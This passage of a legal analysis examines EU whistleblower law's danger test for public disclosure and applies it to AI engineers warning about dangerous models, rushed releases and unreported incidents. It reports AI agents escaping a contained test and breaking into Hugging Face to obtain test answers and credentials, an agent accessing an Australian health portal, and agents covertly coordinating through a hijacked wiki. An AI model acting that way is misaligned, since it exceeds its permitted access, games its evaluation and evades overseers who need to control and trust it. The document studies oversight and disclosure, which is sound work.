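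### Belief, truth and the source of the danger

Under the Directive, the technician needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be dangerous. Germany, Ireland and Italy kept this approach, but the French provision applies "en cas de danger imminent ou manifeste" (in the event of imminent or manifest danger), with no reference to belief or possibility. If the technician's gauge was faulty and the tank was sound, a French employer could argue that the technician is not protected because there was never any danger.

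The technician has a good answer, because a French court should read the provision in line with the Directive. The French rules on evidence also help him. Under Article 10-1 of the amended law, he only has to present facts that allow the court to suppose that he met the conditions for disclosure. His employer must then justify the dismissal.

Irish law expressly requires a whistleblower to reasonably believe that the information "and any allegation contained in it" are substantially true. "Substantially" allows for mistakes of detail. If the technician has seen an odd signature on an inspection certificate, he would be safer publishing what he saw and saying he suspects forgery than asserting that his manager forged it.

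French and Irish law protect some reports that involve no breach, and their danger tests can also be met without one. The French test refers to a danger to the general interest. In Ireland, the danger must come from a "relevant wrongdoing", which includes endangering someone's health or safety. A public warning about lawful but dangerous conduct could therefore qualify in either country. In Germany and Italy, the danger must come from a breach, as in the Directive.

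Ireland's current test replaced an older one in January 2023. Before then, section 10 allowed public disclosure of "exceptionally serious" wrongdoing if this was reasonable in all the circumstances and not for personal gain. The new test is more predictable, but it may exclude very serious wrongdoing whose danger is neither close nor evident. A worker affected by this could argue that Ireland reduced existing protection, which Article 25 of the Directive forbids.

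### Extra conditions

In France, a whistleblower must act in good faith and without direct financial reward. An engineer who sold her story to a magazine would probably fail the second condition, although the Directive has no rule about payment. In a 2020 dismissal case, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that bad faith means knowing that the reported facts are false, not merely failing to prove them. An employee with a grudge can therefore still act in good faith.

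France also makes the danger test unavailable where a disclosure harms the interests of national defence and security. This exception can apply to unclassified information, while a separate provision excludes classified information from whistleblower protection altogether. The defence and security exception could affect someone who reveals that an AI model has found flaws in software used by the armed forces.

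In Italy, a person generally loses protection if a court finds them criminally liable for defamation or false accusation, even if they can still appeal. Civil liability has the same effect if they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Germany bans the publication of incorrect information about breaches, but only people who know that it is incorrect risk a fine. An honest mistake does not remove protection under German law if the person had adequate grounds to believe the information.

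### If the danger test fails

People who fail the danger test may still be able to go public after an unsuccessful report. National rules on this differ more than the wording of the danger test does. Ireland's are the most generous of the four. Under section 10, an earlier report to the employer is enough if it did not lead to appropriate action in time, whereas the Directive requires a report to an authority.

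Section 10 also accepts an earlier report under section 7B, which appears to cover reports to EU bodies, and does not require that report to have failed. On a literal reading, an engineer in Dublin could report to the AI Office and speak to a journalist the next day. A court might suspect a drafting mistake, but the Directive allows national rules that favour the reporting person.

The Directive leaves open whether a report to a competent EU body counts as an external report that can lead to public disclosure. French law expressly counts it as one, and a government decree sets the waiting period. Anonymous external reports do not count for this purpose, so an engineer in Paris who uses the AI Office's anonymous inbox cannot rely on the Office's inaction to justify public disclosure, though she could still rely on the danger test.

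In Italy, the question is whether the person received feedback in time, not whether anyone took appropriate action. This helps someone who hears nothing while an authority investigates, but hurts someone who receives a timely reply from an authority that has done nothing useful, since the Directive might leave her free to publish.

### What the Commission's review covered

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the review of national statutes mentioned earlier, has a chapter on the conditions for protection. According to Nowers's *Conformity Check*, the report is eleven pages long and covers 24 of the 27 Member States. It compares national statutes with the Directive but does not assess how they work in practice. A&O Shearman's *European Commission Report on EU Whistleblowing Directive* (2024) links this gap to the short time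 the Directive had applied. The report therefore cannot show whether people who relied on the danger test kept their protection.

One of its findings on scope still affects public disclosure. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024) records that one Member State covers only reports made to protect the public interest. An employee there could have strong evidence of danger and still have her motives challenged, although recital 32 of the Directive treats motives as irrelevant. Article 27 also required the Commission to report on the impact of the national laws by 17 December 2025. That report is a better place to look for evidence on Article 15, because Member States should have had several years of statistics to submit by then.

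### Sweden and direct disclosure to the press

Under Article 15(2) of the European Union's Directive, the conditions for public disclosure do not apply where someone "directly discloses information to the press" and is protected by specific national rules on freedom of expression and information.

Sweden is the best-known example. It adopted its first Freedom of the Press Act in 1766, and its constitution now lets people give the media information for publication, including much that they would otherwise have to keep secret. Public authorities generally may not try to identify the source or retaliate. A Swedish civil servant who discovers that her agency uses an unlawful AI system can therefore call a newspaper without showing any danger or reporting to anyone first.

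An engineer at a private AI company in Sweden has much less protection under this system. If she asks for anonymity, a journalist must normally keep her identity secret, but the ban on retaliation binds public bodies. A 2017 law extended similar protection to workers at some publicly funded private employers, such as schools and care homes, but not to those at technology companies in general. If her employer identifies and dismisses her, she will probably have to rely on Sweden's ordinary whistleblower statute, which has its own conditions for going public.

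It is unclear whether the Directive protects an engineer who speaks to the press in Sweden when the constitutional system does not. The better reading of Article 15(2) is that it leaves to national law only disclosures made under the national system, because the text refers to disclosures "pursuant to" those rules. The engineer could then still rely on the danger test. Article 15(2) could also be read as leaving all disclosures to the Swedish press to national law, but then a provision meant to preserve stronger national protection would give her less protection than an engineer in Germany.

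Article 15(2) of the Italian decree serves a different purpose from Article 15(2) of the Directive. It preserves journalists' right to protect their sources and does not exempt anyone from the danger test.

### What courts have decided about whistleblower laws

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled against several Member States that were late in adopting whistleblower laws. In April 2024, it ordered Poland to pay €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. In March 2025, it imposed penalties on Germany, Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and Estonia. Germany's was the largest, at €34 million. The Court applied its settled rule that a state cannot excuse such a delay by pointing to problems in its own legal system. These cases were about missing laws, so the Court did not have to interpret Article 15.

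In *Baranya v Rosderra Irish Meats* (2021), Ireland's Supreme Court considered the case of a meat plant worker who was dismissed after telling his employer that his job was causing him pain. A lower body had treated this as a personal grievance. The Supreme Court held that a complaint about danger to the worker's own health could be a protected disclosure, and sent the case back for a decision on the facts. Ireland has since excluded some purely personal grievances from its statute.

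*Baranya* supports a broad reading of "relevant wrongdoing", but it concerned a complaint to an employer, so the worker did not need to show an imminent or manifest danger. The French ruling on good faith did not depend on those words either.

### What the human rights cases add

A judge can also look to the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which recitals 31 and 33 of the Directive mention. That case law carries legal weight because Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives freedom of expression the same meaning and scope as it has under the European Convention on Human Rights, although EU law may protect it further.

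The human rights court does not use a danger test. In *Guja*, the case of the Moldovan press officer, one of the leaked letters suggested that a senior politician was interfering in a case against police officers. The Court considered six factors in deciding that his dismissal violated his freedom of expression:

- whether he had another effective way to report;
- the public interest in the information;
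- whether the information was authentic;
- the harm to the employer;
- his motive;
- the severity of the sanction.

Nobody faced an imminent danger in *Guja*. The chief prosecutor had known about the letter for about six months and had shown no sign of responding, so the facts resemble those covered by the Directive's separate exception for a low prospect of effective action. This weakens an employer's argument that the phrase "last resort" in *Guja* defines the danger test, because the Court was deciding what someone should do when no danger requires a faster response.

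*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) is closer to a danger case. A nurse in a Berlin care home repeatedly told her managers that the home had too few staff to look after elderly patients properly. She then filed a criminal complaint against the company. Prosecutors closed the case, and the company dismissed her. The Court again found a violation, partly because the patients were vulnerable and often could not complain for themselves. It also held that she did not have to predict whether the investigation would lead to charges.

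This supports protecting a technician whose fear was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. It is weaker support for going to the press, because the nurse first used internal channels and then filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors, which under the Directive would be closer to an external report than to a public disclosure.

*Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021) shows that a sincere fear of danger may not be enough to protect a whistleblower. A hospital doctor suspected from electronic files that a colleague was killing patients with morphine. He reported this to prosecutors and lost his job. He could have quickly checked the paper files, which would have shown that the suspicion was clearly unfounded. The Court found no violation, even though the suspected danger was extremely serious and he had not gone to the press. A person relying on the danger test should therefore make any check that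 takes minutes and does not alert the people responsible.

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), an employee of the accounting firm PwC gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The human rights court ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the fine violated his freedom of expression, because the public interest in the information outweighed the harm to PwC. It accepted that people may bypass internal channels if the channels are unreliable, using them risks retaliation, or the information concerns the employer's core business. The tax practices were legal, so the media was the only realistic way to raise the alarm. Like *Guja*, the case did not involve an imminent danger.

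The better view is that a technician who meets the danger test does not also have to justify the damage to his employer's reputation. An employer could use *Guja* and *Halet* to argue that the disclosure must do more good for the public than harm to the company, and the reference to balancing in recital 33 gives this argument some support. But Article 15 does not tell courts to weigh the two in each case. The EU legislature seems to have done that weighing when it chose the conditions for public disclosure.

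## Would a warning about dangerous model capabilities pass the test?

Unlike the technician at the chemical plant, who could measure the wall of his tank, an engineer who thinks an AI model is dangerous usually has only a few test results. Other experts may read those results differently, and she may not know everything the company is doing about them. Courts do not seem to have applied the danger test to an AI model yet, so the last column of the table is a prediction. It assumes that the engineer works in the EU and that the model has systemic risk under the AI Act.

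| Situation | Most likely breach | Would going straight to the press pass the danger test? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are acting on outside systems without permission, and the company has not reported it | Failure to reduce the risk or to report the incident | Probably, while the intrusion continues or its victims remain exposed |
| The company's tests show serious help with biological weapons, and safeguards are missing from a model in use | Failure to mitigate the risk | Probably |
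| Tests reveal a dangerous capability, but the company has restricted access and is working on safeguards | Probably none | Probably not, unless she knows that the restrictions don't work |
| A researcher expects future models to escape human control | None | No |

### Agents acting on outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could attack software. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the company switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, escaped and broke into Hugging Face without being told to, apparently to get the answers to the test.

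Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI also notified the EU authorities. An employee would therefore have had at most five days to reveal something that OpenAI knew and the public did not.

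Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that it was not reportable, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market and the duty to report incidents applies only to models already on it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that the attack may not have been a "serious incident", because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

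Two facts support Herbosch's conclusion. First, the intruder collected passwords and access keys, according to HSF Kramer. If these exposed personal data, the incident may have led to an infringement of data protection law. That law protects a fundamental right, so the infringement could bring the incident within the definition. Second, Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models as unreleased. If the other was already on the market, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it. OpenAI would probably respond that the unreleased model was mainly responsible.

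The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The news service MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exclusion applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The AI Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which poorly fits an accidental escape. The Commission considers that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market.

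This dispute matters less for an engineer than for the company, because she needs only reasonable grounds to consider the conduct a breach. She can cite Herbosch's analysis and the Commission's position. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the AI Office's first requests for information covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. An engineer could reasonably conclude from this that poor containment is a breach of Article 55.

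Other laws may offer her a second ground. HSF Kramer explains that a personal data breach is reportable even if no human carried out the attack. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation responsible for the data normally has 72 hours to notify the authority. That organisation is usually the one the agents entered, so the AI company may not breach this duty by staying silent. Computer crime laws help less because they often require a person who intended the intrusion, a point Fischer and Presta make about the main American statute.

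The danger is easiest to show while the agents still have access. Suppose they are inside the systems of a company that supplies software to hospitals, and managers have decided to finish an internal investigation before telling anyone. The danger is manifest to anyone who has seen the access logs, and it is imminent because the agents could disrupt the hospitals at any moment. Stopping the agents may not end the danger, since other attackers could use stolen passwords or an opening that the agents left behind. The victims cannot protect themselves if they don't know about it.

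An earlier intrusion shows how long such a silence can last. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September. Fischer and Presta write that it emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

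Suppose an OpenAI employee in the EU had known about the access in late August. She could have suspected that the incident report was late, though the same doubts about the AI Act would apply. But the access had happened two months earlier, and the portal held statistics. Unless she knew that the agent could still get in or had taken patients' records, a court would probably find the danger neither imminent nor manifest. She would have been much safer reporting to the AI Office.

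She might also have wanted to warn the Australian government herself. The Directive does not clearly protect this, because a foreign government is not a competent authority and a private email does not put information in the public domain. The same applies to a call to Hugging Face's security team. The gap is odd because the victim is often best placed to limit the damage.

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes an incident that stayed undisclosed for longer but showed less evidence of danger. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks. An employee could have revealed something managers were keeping quiet,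 but nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. She could argue that agents coordinating out of sight might do something worse next time, but she would need more evidence to support a claim about future danger.

To rely on the danger test, an engineer should have evidence both of the intrusion and of the company's failure to act. Access logs and an internal incident record could show the intrusion. The failure to act is harder to show because reports to the AI Office are not generally public. In the wiki case, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach, as TNW notes, so silence on the third day does not show that a report is late. The engineer should ask the legal department whether it has sent a report, if she can do so safely.

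An employee may also not know that the company has already reported an incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. An employee who saw only the applications might have wrongly suspected a cover-up.

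The case for going to an authority becomes stronger once the agents have stopped. According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office can demand access to a model and require the company to reduce a risk, neither of which a newspaper can do. But when the Office gained these powers, the unit in charge of using them had 36 people, according to TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. If hospitals need to disconnect a system immediately, a public warning may reach them sooner than action by the Office.

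### Missing safeguards against biological weapons

Suppose a company's own tests show that its model can give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon. The model is already in use. The company has told the AI Office that a filter blocks such requests, but an engineer discovers that the filter does not run for business customers.

The breach here is the missing safeguard. Article 55 does not require this particular filter, so the company could try to show that another measure reduces the risk, such as checks on who its customers are. If it has no adequate substitute, it has found a serious risk and failed to mitigate it.

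A customer could get the model's help with building a weapon today, and nobody could take that help back. If "imminent" depends on how much time remains to prevent the harm, the danger is much closer than the attack. Her employer would say that the danger is not imminent because building the weapon could take months or years. The danger is also manifest if the test results are clear and she has confirmed that the filter is off. The danger can qualify even though a criminal would have to misuse the model.

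The employer could also quote Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that the risks currently lie mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a possible future risk. This would be weak evidence against the engineer, because she was speaking about AI in general and had not seen the tests of this model.

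The best evidence would combine the test report with proof that the filter is missing from the same version of the model. An alarming test result on its own does not show what customers can obtain, because companies often test a model without its safeguards to find out what it can do. A missing filter is less worrying if the tests found that the model adds little to what people could already learn from textbooks.

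The risk estimate depends heavily on the quality of the tests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three customers try to build a weapon in the four months that an authority needs to act. Without useful help from the model, each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.3%. If the unfiltered model raises each person's chance to 1%, the combined chance rises to about 3%. If the tests exaggerated the model's help and each person's true chance is 0.2%, the combined chance is only about 0.6%. Neither the engineer nor the company's biologists could tell with much confidence which figure is right. In both cases the missing filter adds to the risk of mass deaths, and a court should not expect the engineer to know exactly how much.

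This is probably the strongest of the four cases under the danger test. Publication could also do the most damage here, because an article might tell dangerous people which model to use and how to get around its protections. The company may be able to turn the filter on within an hour, and the AI Office can require it to act. The engineer can report to both on the same day. If managers already know and refuse to act, she has a much better reason to warn the public, though she should still keep the details of the weakness out of the article.

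If she goes straight to the press instead, a judge might find her belief more convincing if she can explain why a public warning was likely to reduce the danger.

### A dangerous capability with restricted access

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It began a limited rollout two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities. The publicly released version refuses advanced cyber requests.

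"Critical" is OpenAI's own label for what the model can do. An engineer might regard it as an admission of manifest danger, but Article 55 does not ban dangerous capabilities. If the company assessed the risk properly and its restrictions work, it has probably complied, which would leave no breach for the danger test to apply to. The designation is also public, so repeating it would reveal nothing new.

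Virkkunen takes a stricter view of such announcements. According to cash.ch, she suggested some warnings from AI companies might be marketing, but said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This political position is reasonable and might encourage the AI Office to look closely at a model like Astra. However, under the AI Act, a company's own description of its model is not a reason to prohibit its release.

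To have a case, the engineer would need evidence about the safeguards. She might know that simple rephrasing defeats the refusals, that the company does not check who its testers are, or that an outsider could steal the model and run it without restrictions. Each of these could breach Article 55. The theft risk is especially important because the level of security required presumably depends on how much damage a stolen model could do.

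Safeguards that are still "under way" are harder to assess. Suppose a company needs six weeks to finish training a model to refuse dangerous requests. If only forty vetted researchers can use the model in the meantime, and the company monitors what they do, the remaining danger is small. If anyone can pay to use it, someone could use it in an attack before the safeguard is ready. The second situation is much closer to the biological weapons case, even though managers in both could truthfully say they were working on the problem.

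The AI Office is usually the better place to report this kind of concern. It can compare what the engineer saw with what the company told it, and ask about safeguards she did not know about. A newspaper would have to rely mostly on her account and the company's reply, and its article could show attackers which protections were unfinished. She could have good reason to go public if she knew that attackers were already getting through the restrictions and that managers were leaving the restrictions unchanged.

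### A forecast that models will escape control

A researcher might believe that the models her company plans to build in three years will be able to escape human control. The incident at Hugging Face gives her some evidence, since those agents left an environment meant to contain them. But even if her forecast is correct, the Directive does not protect her disclosure unless she can identify a rule that her company has broken or is very likely to break.

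She would also struggle with the rest of the danger test. A danger three years away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. A distant danger may sometimes count as imminent if it is certain to occur, but few researchers would claim certainty about the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. The danger is not manifest either, because people who know the same facts disagree about whether it is real.

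The AI Act covers loss of control for current models, so she can look for a specific breach. The Code of Practice lists loss of control among the systemic risks that companies should assess. If her company relies on the Code but left this risk out of its assessment, or if a manager deleted results that supported her concern, she has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of Article 55 and can report it to the AI Office. To go straight to the press, she would still have to explain why the missing assessment may create an imminent or manifest danger now, which could be difficult if the current model shows no sign of being able to escape.

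A change in the law could bring more of these warnings within the Directive. GovAI recommends requiring companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If the EU adopted this, companies would have to report a model's failed attempt to escape, and concealing it would be a breach. The evidence behind the researcher's general forecast might then qualify, although the forecast itself still would not.

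The Directive matters when an employee wants to reveal what she learned at work. She does not need to rely on it to discuss her views using information that is already public. Her employment contract and her country's rules on free expression would determine how far she could criticise her employer.

### When tests are uncertain and experts disagree

In all four cases, the engineer may be wrong about what a model can do. A test can exaggerate the danger if it leaves out obstacles that a real attacker would face, or understate it if the testers run out of time or do not find the best way to use the model. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate and that good evaluations required expertise and enough time. A court should not demand more certainty from one engineer than the Commission thinks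 a professional evaluation can easily provide.

Doubt about a test is also a reason to involve the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it gathers is insufficient. It could then repeat the test, which a journalist usually cannot do.

Under the danger test, the engineer's belief can be reasonable even if some experts reject it, but their disagreement makes the danger harder to call manifest. If three of the five company biologists who tested the model think it provides serious help with a weapon, she has good grounds for believing them, and might have good grounds even if only two did. Her employer would therefore have a stronger argument that the danger was not manifest than that her belief was unreasonable.

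It also matters what experts disagree about. If they agree that a filter is missing and that the model gives dangerous answers, but disagree about how many people could use those answers, a court can still assess a specific danger, though its size is uncertain. A court has much less to assess if they disagree about whether AI could ever escape human control. An engineer should find out exactly what her colleagues dispute and keep a record of any who share her concern.

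Her most serious problem may be that she sees only part of the company's safeguards. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena listed basic facts that outsiders still lacked:

- how hard the test environment was to escape;
- what instructions and incentives the agents had;
- how their safeguards differed from those of public models;
- how difficult it was to stop them;
- whether earlier incidents had given a warning.

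An engineer can use the same list to find gaps in her own knowledge. Someone who tests models without filters may know nothing about the team that monitors accounts, and people on that team may never see the raw test results.

After *Gawlik*, the case of the hospital doctor who had not looked at the paper files, she should make any quick and discreet check that could disprove her suspicion. She cannot be expected to investigate the whole company, particularly if that would mean opening files she has no right to see.

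The engineer should not assume that unseen safeguards exist either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. It also argues that the opacity of AI companies makes safety claims hard to verify. If the engineer asks a manager what protects the public and gets only a vague assurance that another team is handling it, her concern becomes somewhat more reasonable.

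### How low a probability is enough?

Even a very small chance of catastrophic harm could arguably meet the danger test. People accept more risk of a minor injury than of a death, and more risk of one death than of a million. If the harm is also irreversible, nobody can correct a decision to wait. Kierans and colleagues make a similar argument about legal liability, comparing the loss of control over an AI system to a nuclear meltdown. They argue that the discussion of who is liable must begin when the risks are visible, before any disaster, because the damage could exceed what an industry could pay for. However, they recognise that the likelihood of catastrophe can seem less clear for AI than for nuclear power.

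The faulty valve on the gas tank had an 8% chance of causing 50 deaths before an authority could act, or about four expected deaths. A four-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people gives the same expected number. If a court looked only at expected deaths, it would have to treat the two risks as equally serious.

The reply is that almost any frontier model would then be a manifest danger. No company could easily prove that its most capable model has less than a four-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe. According to cash.ch, some people in the industry have warned that they cannot entirely rule out AI wiping out humanity. If such statements were enough, employees at every leading AI company could go public without first reporting to the authorities whenever they found a breach, and the danger test would hardly restrict anyone.

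This reply is persuasive against a test based only on expected deaths, but it leaves out the requirement that the danger come from the breach. The test therefore depends on how much danger the breach adds. In the missing-filter example, the breach raised the chance of a successful attack from about 0.3% to 3%. If the company had instead sent the AI Office a document two days late, the model would be equally dangerous, but the breach would have added almost no danger.

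The requirement of a breach only partly solves the problem, because Article 55 sets no precise level to which companies must reduce systemic risks. Someone who fears a catastrophe can therefore nearly always argue that the safeguards are inadequate and that this inadequacy is the breach. The word "manifest" can add a further limit if courts require a specific account of how the harm could happen, with evidence that others could check.

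The most sensible approach is to accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, but only where this kind of evidence supports it. Under this approach, the engineer who found the missing filter should succeed with a 3% risk, and perhaps with a much smaller one. The researcher who expects future models to escape might fail even if she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, because she has no breach to point to and a court can't check the forecast behind her estimate.

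## Would a warning about a rushed release pass the test?

A planned release has a date, which many warnings about AI lack. If a dangerous model goes on sale on Thursday, an engineer can explain why the danger is close without predicting when somebody will misuse the model. But the danger test also requires a breach, and rushing is not a breach in itself. A company that does everything the AI Act requires in one week has complied with it. The engineer therefore has to find out which required steps the company skipped to meet its date.

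### What a company must do before release

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline for evaluating a model or reducing its risks, but under recital 114, evaluation should take place in particular before a model first goes on the market. A company that evaluates a model only after release has already exposed the public to any risks it finds.

Companies that have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) have more precise deadlines. The table lists the main steps in its safety chapter.

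| Step | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Approve a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable | At least two weeks before release |
| Complete a full risk assessment, including evaluations of the model | Before release |
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model, unless an exception applies | Before release |
| Decide that the remaining risks are acceptable | Before release |
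| Give the AI Office a report on the model, including the test results | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers that the company is acting in good faith |

If the risks are not acceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the process also applies before a significant update to an existing model. A rushed update can therefore raise the same questions as a rushed launch.

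A company that uses the extra 15 business days for its full report must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It can send the detailed test results later, so the AI Office might not discover a missing evaluation until three weeks after the release, unless somebody inside the company reports it first.

The Code also lets companies skip some work. They don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They can go without outside evaluators if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. An engineer who sees a gap in the test schedule should check whether one of these exceptions explains it.

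### Shortened, omitted and misreported tests

A short evaluation can be adequate. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, but a team that automated its tests or prepared them in advance might need less. An engineer who knows only that a test took five days has a weak case for a breach. Her case is stronger if she can show what the team failed to do for lack of time, such as investigating a result that made no sense.

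In a July 2024 Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet GPT-4o's May launch date. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners". A member of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, admitted that the timing had been squeezed but considered a week sufficient. The team had rehearsed the tests and agreed with executives that, if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

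Article 55 did not apply in 2024, but the dispute helps show how such a warning would fare now. The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass its safety evaluation. They objected to a bad process and did not claim that the model was dangerous, so going straight to the press would probably have failed the danger test, even if a week was too short for a proper evaluation.

The complaints a year later also concerned what testers had left out. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com article, relays a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025, in which eight people said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The critics also said that OpenAI had tested intermediate versions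 of its models instead of the final ones, and had limited a specialised test for misuse, in which testers train a model further to bring out dangerous abilities, to older and less capable models.

OpenAI answered that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. There was no standard requirement for the additional training at the time, and OpenAI said it followed best practices.

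The lack of a standard would be a weaker defence today. The Code cites additional training as an example of how to bring out a model's full abilities, and it requires testers to match what a relevant attacker could do. If a company now skipped such training when testing a model that criminals could retrain, an engineer could reasonably suspect a breach of Article 55. Testing an intermediate version is easier to defend if the model changed little afterwards and the company allowed a sufficient safety margin when judging the results.

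A company might also skip a test but tell the AI Office that it ran it. This is probably the easiest breach to prove, because the engineer can compare the company's claim with its files. A false report would also be strong evidence that the company had not met Article 55. But it is often a poor reason to go to the press, because the engineer can tell the Office the truth and the Office has the power to act on it. She has a better case for publishing if the false report hides a result so bad that people need protection before the Office could respond.

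### The dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026

Someone can object to a launch without reporting a breach. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, the company says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that she had also raised child-safety concerns and lost her job within weeks of objecting. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. The public facts do not establish who is right.

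If the same dispute arose in Paris, the Directive's reversed burden of proof would help the executive only if she first showed that she had made a protected report. Allowing adults to view sexual content does not in itself breach the AI Act. A warning about children might qualify if it concerned a breach of another law that the Directive covers, such as unlawful processing of children's data. The danger test would matter only if she had taken her objection to the press.

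The Code goes further than the Directive in one respect. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is a company that does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, even if that information does not concern a breach. But this is only an example of good practice, so a dismissed employee probably could not enforce it in court.

### Ten days before release

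Suppose a company in Paris plans to release a model with systemic risk on Thursday 11 February 2027. On Monday 1 February, an engineer learns that managers have dropped an evaluation of whether the model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. The company relies on the Code, and its own safety framework requires this evaluation.

She spends Monday checking for innocent explanations, such as outside experts having run the test or the company relying on an earlier assessment that is still valid. She finds neither, and writes down what she checked and when. If she is unsure how much the omission matters, she could try Third Opinion, an AIWI service that Koivula and Koch describe. It lets insiders anonymously ask a panel of experts questions without revealing confidential information, though assembling a panel could use up several of her ten days.

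On Tuesday, she reports to the company and the AI Office, and puts the release date in each report's first line. She uses the company's official channel and asks that the executive who monitors systemic risk be told. Under the Code, a company can meet part of its duties by giving this job to someone who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission notes in its report on these roles that the company's safety framework must describe who holds them, so she can look up whom to ask for.

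The company can act fastest. On Wednesday 3 February, managers could postpone the release, limit it to a few users or start the missing evaluation. If the evaluation started that day and took 20 business days, it would finish on 2 March, almost three weeks after the planned release on 11 February. A manager who promises to finish it before the release should be able to explain how.

By Monday 8 February, nobody has replied. The company has until Tuesday to acknowledge her report. Under its own commitments, the AI Office has until Thursday, the day of the release, to confirm receipt, and until 22 February to say whether it is competent to handle the report. Its feedback might not arrive before May. The Office may move faster because of the release date, and a formal request for information might make the company wait. The engineer writes to both again and asks whether the release is still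 going ahead.

On Wednesday 10 February, managers reply that they know about the missing evaluation and will release the model the next day. A newspaper that already had her evidence could publish within hours, but a careful journalist would want to check the evidence and ask the company for comment. The article could warn the public and put pressure on the company, but it could not establish whether the model is safe.

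Whether she meets the danger test on Wednesday depends on what else she knows. A missing evaluation leaves open whether the model is dangerous, and a court would want some reason to fear that it is. If the previous model was of little use for biology and the new one is only slightly more capable, she has good evidence of a breach but little evidence of danger. She would probably fail the test, even with one day left.

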